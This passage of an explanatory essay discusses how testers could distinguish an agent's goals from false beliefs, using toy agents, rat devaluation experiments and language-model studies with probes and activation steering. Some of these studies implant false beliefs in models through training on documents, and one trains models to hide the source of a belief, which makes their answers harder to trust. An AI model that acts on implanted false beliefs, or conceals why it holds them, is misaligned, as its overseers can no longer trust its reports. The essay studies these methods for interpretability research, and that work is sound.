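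Claims that conflicted with basic knowledge were more fragile, and the result could depend on the question. One model had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used this law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

A belief can resist evidence even if nobody implanted it. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) studies language models that act in simulated environments. It adds yes-or-no questions to the agent's history, such as whether it has picked up an object, and the answers show beliefs that did not update to match what the agent had just observed. In addition, a network that has stopped learning can respond to the empty rooms only if they are in its current input.

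The test can also misclassify a goal as a belief if G learns its preferences by counting and spends a long time in blue rooms.

### Forecasts when the agent has no control

Now a coin decides which room the agent enters, and the tester asks the agent beforehand what it will find. Both agents give red a probability of 0.5, but B expects food half the time and G expects none. This test also works on the stubborn B, because the tester only has to learn B's beliefs, not change them.

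The question has to be about food, because the two agents agree about colour. A tester studying an unfamiliar network may not know that food matters, and would then have to ask about many features of red rooms before finding the false belief. The tester can still use the question about colour to detect a third kind of agent, whose goal has replaced its forecast, as happened with the hand on the ruler. That agent would give red a probability of 0.9 even though a coin toss decides the colour.

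It is hard to be sure that a model's answer is a forecast. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a purely conversational language model has no strong distinction between acting and communicating. If such a model's preference for red amounts to a tendency to write "red", it may write "red" when asked how a coin with a red side will land, whatever it expects. The tester should therefore use an agent that can do more than talk.

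Even then, the agent's actions may not follow its answers. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with a locked door. They describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and then walked into it.

Instead of asking the network, a tester can use a probe, a small separate model that learns to predict something from the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to reconstruct the map of a grid from gpt-oss-20b's activations, then checked the agent's moves against both this map and the real grid. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right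 on the reconstructed one. They conclude that many of the agent's failures came from an inaccurate representation of its surroundings, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

This is the right kind of comparison for separating G from B, but the probe also makes mistakes. Averaged over the grid sizes, about 87 percent of the agent's moves were right on the real grid and only 82.5 percent on the reconstructed one. The agent apparently used information that the probe missed, so some of the errors in the map must come from the probe.

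### A change of need

A tester can instead change how much B wants food, without changing what it knows about the rooms. After a large meal, B's C for food might be flat, at 0.5 and 0.5, and it would then choose red half the time. If food had made it ill and reversed its C, it would choose red only 10 percent of the time. G would still choose red 90 percent of the time. Neither agent has learned anything about the rooms, so the stubborn B's stronger belief doesn't make it react any less than the other B.

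Psychologists call this outcome devaluation and have used it on rats since the early 1980s. *Inhibition of vascular adhesion protein 1 protects dopamine neurons* describes a typical procedure. Rats first learned to press a lever for a sugar solution. They then drank the solution freely in separate tubs on each of three days, and half received an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, the rats had access to the lever again for ten minutes at a time, but pressing it produced nothing. If it had delivered sugar, the rats could have learned from the taste that pressing now led to something unpleasant, and the test would have measured new learning.

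*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* reports the classic result. Rats that had been made averse to their reward pressed a lever much less than untreated rats, although nothing had happened at the lever to discourage them. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with their new dislike of what it produced. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, which used two levers and two foods, rats that had eaten their fill of one food pressed its lever less than the other, so the effect wasn't just a general loss of energy.

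The test can fail because of habit. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned to reject sugar pellets after injections that made them ill, but they pressed a lever as much as healthy rats when it delivered no pellets. Their distaste reduced their pressing only once the lever delivered pellets again. On the unrewarded test alone, they look like G, as if they had wanted to press the lever itself. Yon and colleagues describe compulsion without expected pleasure in addiction, which would also look like a goal on this test.

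A tester can separate G from an agent with a habit by swapping the rooms. If the red room has always been on the left, an agent with a habit of turning left will now end up in the blue room, while G will turn right. G would also use a door it had never used if it could see that the door led to a red room.

A prompt can change a language model's preferences, much as hunger changes an animal's. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks, and worked out a utility for each task from the choices. They trained a probe to predict these utilities from the models' activations. Adding "you adore cheese" or its opposite to the prompt changed how the models chose among tasks about cheese, and the probe's readings tracked these changes with a correlation of about 0.95.

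The sentence about cheese doesn't contain any information about the tasks, so the change resembles devaluation. A tester could tell B that it has just eaten and see whether it still chooses red. A prompt is less precise than a meal, though, because the model might treat it as an instruction to avoid food or as a description of a character to play.

### Forecasts about another agent

B's belief is about the rooms, so it should affect what B expects to happen to anyone who enters them. G has no reason to think that others share its liking for red. Suppose a hungry visitor arrives, and both agents know that the visitor wants food as much as B does and knows what is in each room. B predicts that the visitor will choose red with probability 0.90. G knows that both rooms are empty, so it predicts 0.50.

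This test fails if G assumes that everyone is like itself, since it will then predict 0.90 as well. Asking what the visitor would find in the red room is safer than asking where it would go. B could also be optimistic only about itself, in which case it would give the right answer about the visitor and look like G.

Arghal and colleagues found a real case where this test would be useful. They placed a key that opened nothing in some grids, and their prompt explained what keys and doors do. The agent still picked up the key in 17 percent of its runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key. When there were two equally short routes to the goal, it collected the useless key 67 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

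That association could be a liking for keys, as in G, or a false belief that the key will be needed, as in B. A tester could show the model the same grid and ask whether another player could reach the goal without the key. If the model's answer was yes and it still went for the key, a false belief about this grid would be less likely.

Language models can play different characters, so it isn't clear how separate "another agent" is from a model's own choices. Gilg and colleagues trained their probe on the model's default character, a helpful assistant, and then prompted Gemma to play an evil one. The two characters' preferences were slightly opposed, with a correlation of −0.15, but the probe's predictions for the evil character still correlated with that character's own preferences at 0.24. This correlation is weak, but it suggests that the model partly reuses one representation for different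 characters' preferences. A question about a visitor might therefore lead the model to play the visitor, and its answer could mix the visitor's preferences with its own.

### Editing the variable

A tester who can find the responsible variable can change it and watch both the agent's choices and its forecasts. If we reverse G's C, it chooses blue 90 percent of the time, and its forecasts about coins, food and visitors stay the same. If we reverse B's belief about which rooms have food, it also chooses blue 90 percent of the time, but it now expects food whenever the coin sends it to a blue room, and it expects hungry visitors to go there. Editing a belief changes forecasts in general, while editing a goal changes only the choice of action. (Each agent's forecast of its own next choice changes in both cases, so the tester has to leave that one out.)

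B also has a preference, for food. If we reverse it, B avoids red rooms and its forecasts stay the same, just as when we reverse G's liking for red. A tester who found this variable in B would be right to call it a goal, but might label it "likes red". To find out what the goal is, the tester has to check how B behaves in other situations. After this edit, B would also avoid a green room that it knew to contain food, whereas reversing G's liking for red would not change how it treated food.

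Gilg and colleagues made the most successful edit so far. They took the direction their probe had learned in Gemma's activations, added it while the model read one task and subtracted it during the other. Over 150 pairs of tasks, the model's chance of choosing the boosted task rose from about 1 percent at the lowest setting to about 99 percent at the highest. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

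The direction acts like a preference, but the same probe also scored true statements higher than false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma. If the scores are bell-shaped, a simple cut-off would sort about 83 percent of the statements correctly. The assistant may just prefer saying true things, or the direction may also partly represent truth. In the second case, adding it to a sentence about food in the red room could make the model believe the sentence. The main steering experiments measured what the model chose, so they don't show whether the edit also changes its forecasts.

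Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a direction that behaves almost in the opposite way. They used 300 conversations in which a model has to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", from scores of +1 and −1. They compared Qwen3-8B's activations just before and just after an answer satisfied the rule. When they pushed the activations towards success, the model more often said that a half-finished solution to a maths problem would turn out right, and it backtracked less. But raising the value of one option in a list didn't make the model choose it more often.

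So this edit changes a forecast but not the choice between options, which makes the variable look more like a belief about how well things are going. However, training the model to prefer something did affect the variable. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word, and that word then had the highest value among the options in 36 percent of trials, up from 21 percent. When copies had to use their preferred word to name variables in their code, they wrote fewer explanatory comments, as the model also did when the researchers pushed it towards success.

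A preference can therefore affect a forecast. If G became more confident about everything it did in red rooms, its forecasts there would begin to resemble B's. A tester should ask about facts, such as whether there is food, rather than whether things will go well.

Many edits to a network's activations don't change its behavior as intended. Okcu and colleagues looked for a direction in gpt-oss-20b's activations that would make it choose a particular move. Adding the direction produced the intended move in 3.6 percent of cases, the same as adding a random direction. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision worked in 20.8 percent of cases at best. Arghal and colleagues found that transplanting activations changed their agent's moves only when they did it in every layer at once. If an edit has no effect, the variable might still be a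 goal or a belief that the edit failed to reach.

Adding text had a far larger effect. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to it if it had been less than 70 percent sure of its first choice. It switched in 62.5 percent of cases even when it had been at least 95 percent sure. But a sentence like this could work by changing what the model believes about the route or by telling it what to do, so the result doesn't help to separate a goal from a biased belief.

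The same study also combined beliefs read from activations with preferences inferred from choices, and calculated how much value the agent lost by not taking the best action given its beliefs. This loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, although the agent's belief about its location became harder to read with the probe. This shows that acting well on a belief is different from having a sharp one. The study can't settle whether a particular choice came from a preference or a belief, because the preferences were themselves inferred from choices. The inferred preferences also predicted only 45 percent of the agent's moves in new situations, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

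### What should count as a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling something inside a language model a belief:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things that the model should know.
- Coherence: it roughly follows the rules of logic and probability, and doesn't change when someone rephrases a claim.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
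- Use: it helps to determine what the model does.

They wanted several standards because a probe can easily meet one by accident. An earlier truth probe was right more than 80 percent of the time on a set of common facts, but only 40 to 60 percent of the time when the set also included sentences with "not".

G's C meets the standard of use, and it is coherent in the narrow sense that 0.9 and 0.1 add up to 1. But it isn't accurate as a forecast, because a room chosen by a coin isn't red nine times out of ten. B's belief about red rooms is also inaccurate, but it counts as a belief because it belongs to a table of facts about rooms that is right about the blue ones, and presumably about others. A tester therefore has to judge the accuracy of the whole representation instead of a single suspicious entry. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest starting with true beliefs and turning to systematically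 false ones once the method works.

Accuracy at sorting true statements from false ones is a weak standard for a truth probe, since the preference probe from Gemma could also sort most of them. A truth probe is more useful for showing how a network represents a particular falsehood. Slocum and colleagues ran ordinary truth probes on their trained models, and the probes mostly classed the implanted claims as true and the facts those claims replaced as false. A stricter probe, trained to catch implanted falsehoods, still missed the most plausible ones. If probes gave the same results for B's "red rooms have food", that would be good evidence that it is a belief.

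*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses a more modest standard, testing only whether a model's outputs fit a single underlying state of belief. It acknowledges that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that the model believes anything. We don't need to settle that dispute to compare G and B, because the comparison concerns what a variable does, whatever we call it.

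### Measuring control in a T-maze

Wilson and colleagues propose another way to examine an agent. They measure its empowerment, which is how much its choice of action can affect what it observes next. If three actions lead to three observations that never overlap, empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. If every action leads to the same observation, empowerment is zero.

Their simulated agent faces the same choice as the earlier rat. It can visit a cue first or guess which arm of a T-shaped maze to enter, and it can't leave an arm once inside. Here one arm has cheese and the other gives an electric shock. At first, the agent expects a fifty-fifty chance of cheese or shock in either arm, so it effectively has only two different options and its empowerment is 1 bit. Its empowerment drops to zero if it enters an arm, but rises to 1.585 bits if it visits the cue, because it can then tell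 all three actions apart.

Wilson and colleagues set the agent's beliefs by hand to match the maze, and gave it a liking for cheese and an aversion to shocks. They worked out what follows from these known components, and did not recover a preference or a belief from an agent whose components were unknown.

Empowerment wouldn't separate G from B in any case. Wilson and colleagues note that an agent would also give up its empowerment by entering an arm first if it preferred to see the same thing repeatedly or reasoned incorrectly. So a preference and a mistake can have the same effect on the measure. In the coloured rooms, both agents can choose between two distinct observations, so both have 1 bit of empowerment.

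They suggest a change that would come closer to separating the two, which is to count only the kinds of observation that the agent has preferences about. For G this means colour, which it does control, so its real and believed empowerment are both 1 bit. B believes it controls whether it finds food, so its believed empowerment is also 1 bit, but all the rooms are empty and its real empowerment is zero. The gap would reveal B's false belief, but a tester would have to know what B prefers and believes before calculating it.

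### The missing experiment

No study has directly compared preference priors with optimistic beliefs in trained networks that behave alike. Jiang and colleagues trained preferences into a model but not false beliefs, and Slocum and colleagues did the reverse. The studies of gpt-oss-20b used the model unmodified, so nobody knew the right answer in advance. Junker and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of prior in theory but don't test trained networks.

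A direct test would need networks whose makers know whether each network has a goal or a biased belief. *Scaling active inference*, by Tschantz and colleagues, offers a place to start because its agents keep their preference separate from the world model they learn. Testers could first check that the five tests give the right answers on agents like these, then try them on ordinary networks without labelled parts.

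Experimenters could make the ordinary networks by training three groups. The first would learn to enter red rooms, the second to find food in a building where the red rooms contain some, and the third only to turn left, with the red room nearly always on that side. Every network would also learn to forecast the contents of rooms it hadn't chosen. The experimenters would then stop the training and empty the rooms, which would leave the second group with an outdated belief, like the mountain car's.

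The second group would also have to find food in rooms of other colours during training. If food and red always went together, nothing in the training would make a network seek one and not the other, and the experimenters might accidentally create a G and label it a B.

Testers who didn't know which network was which would then run the tests. They could use a fresh copy of the network each time, which isn't possible with a rat. If the training worked as intended, they should see roughly the following:

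| Test | G | Stubborn B | Habit of turning left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing red after 90 empty red rooms | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Forecast of food when a coin picks a red room | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of choosing red after food has caused illness | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Forecast that a hungry visitor will choose red | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Chance of choosing red after the rooms swap sides | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

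The testers would also edit any variables they could find, and record whether the forecasts of food changed along with the choices. If there were equal numbers of each kind of network, testers who guessed would identify a third of them correctly.

A version of this test with language models is nearly possible. Preference training like that used by Jiang and colleagues could produce a G that favours red. For B, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, by Sutradhar and Roger (2026), describes a single model meant to believe any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, each with its claim in the tag, and then tested it on claims it had never seen. On simple questions, the share of answers that relied on the claim without mentioning the tag rose from 9 percent for the original model to 65 percent after training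 on 100 claims and 86 percent after 10,000.

A tester could put "red rooms have food" in the tag. This model dropped claims under pushback more readily than models trained on one claim at a time, so the two training methods could produce both the B that revises its belief easily and the B that resists revision.

But a model might go along with the tag because it has learned to comply. It would then have a goal of acting as if red rooms had food, without believing they do. Sutradhar and Roger checked for this by measuring how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" showed up in the model's activations as it answered. These words were about as faint for false claims in the tag as for true ones, which favours belief. However, Sutradhar and Roger also trained some versions of the model to stop mentioning the tag, and they warn that this makes the share of convincing answers harder to trust.

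Some networks may fit neither G nor B. A network that found most of its food in red rooms could acquire two goals, food and the colour red. After food had made it ill, it would choose red less often than G but more often than B.
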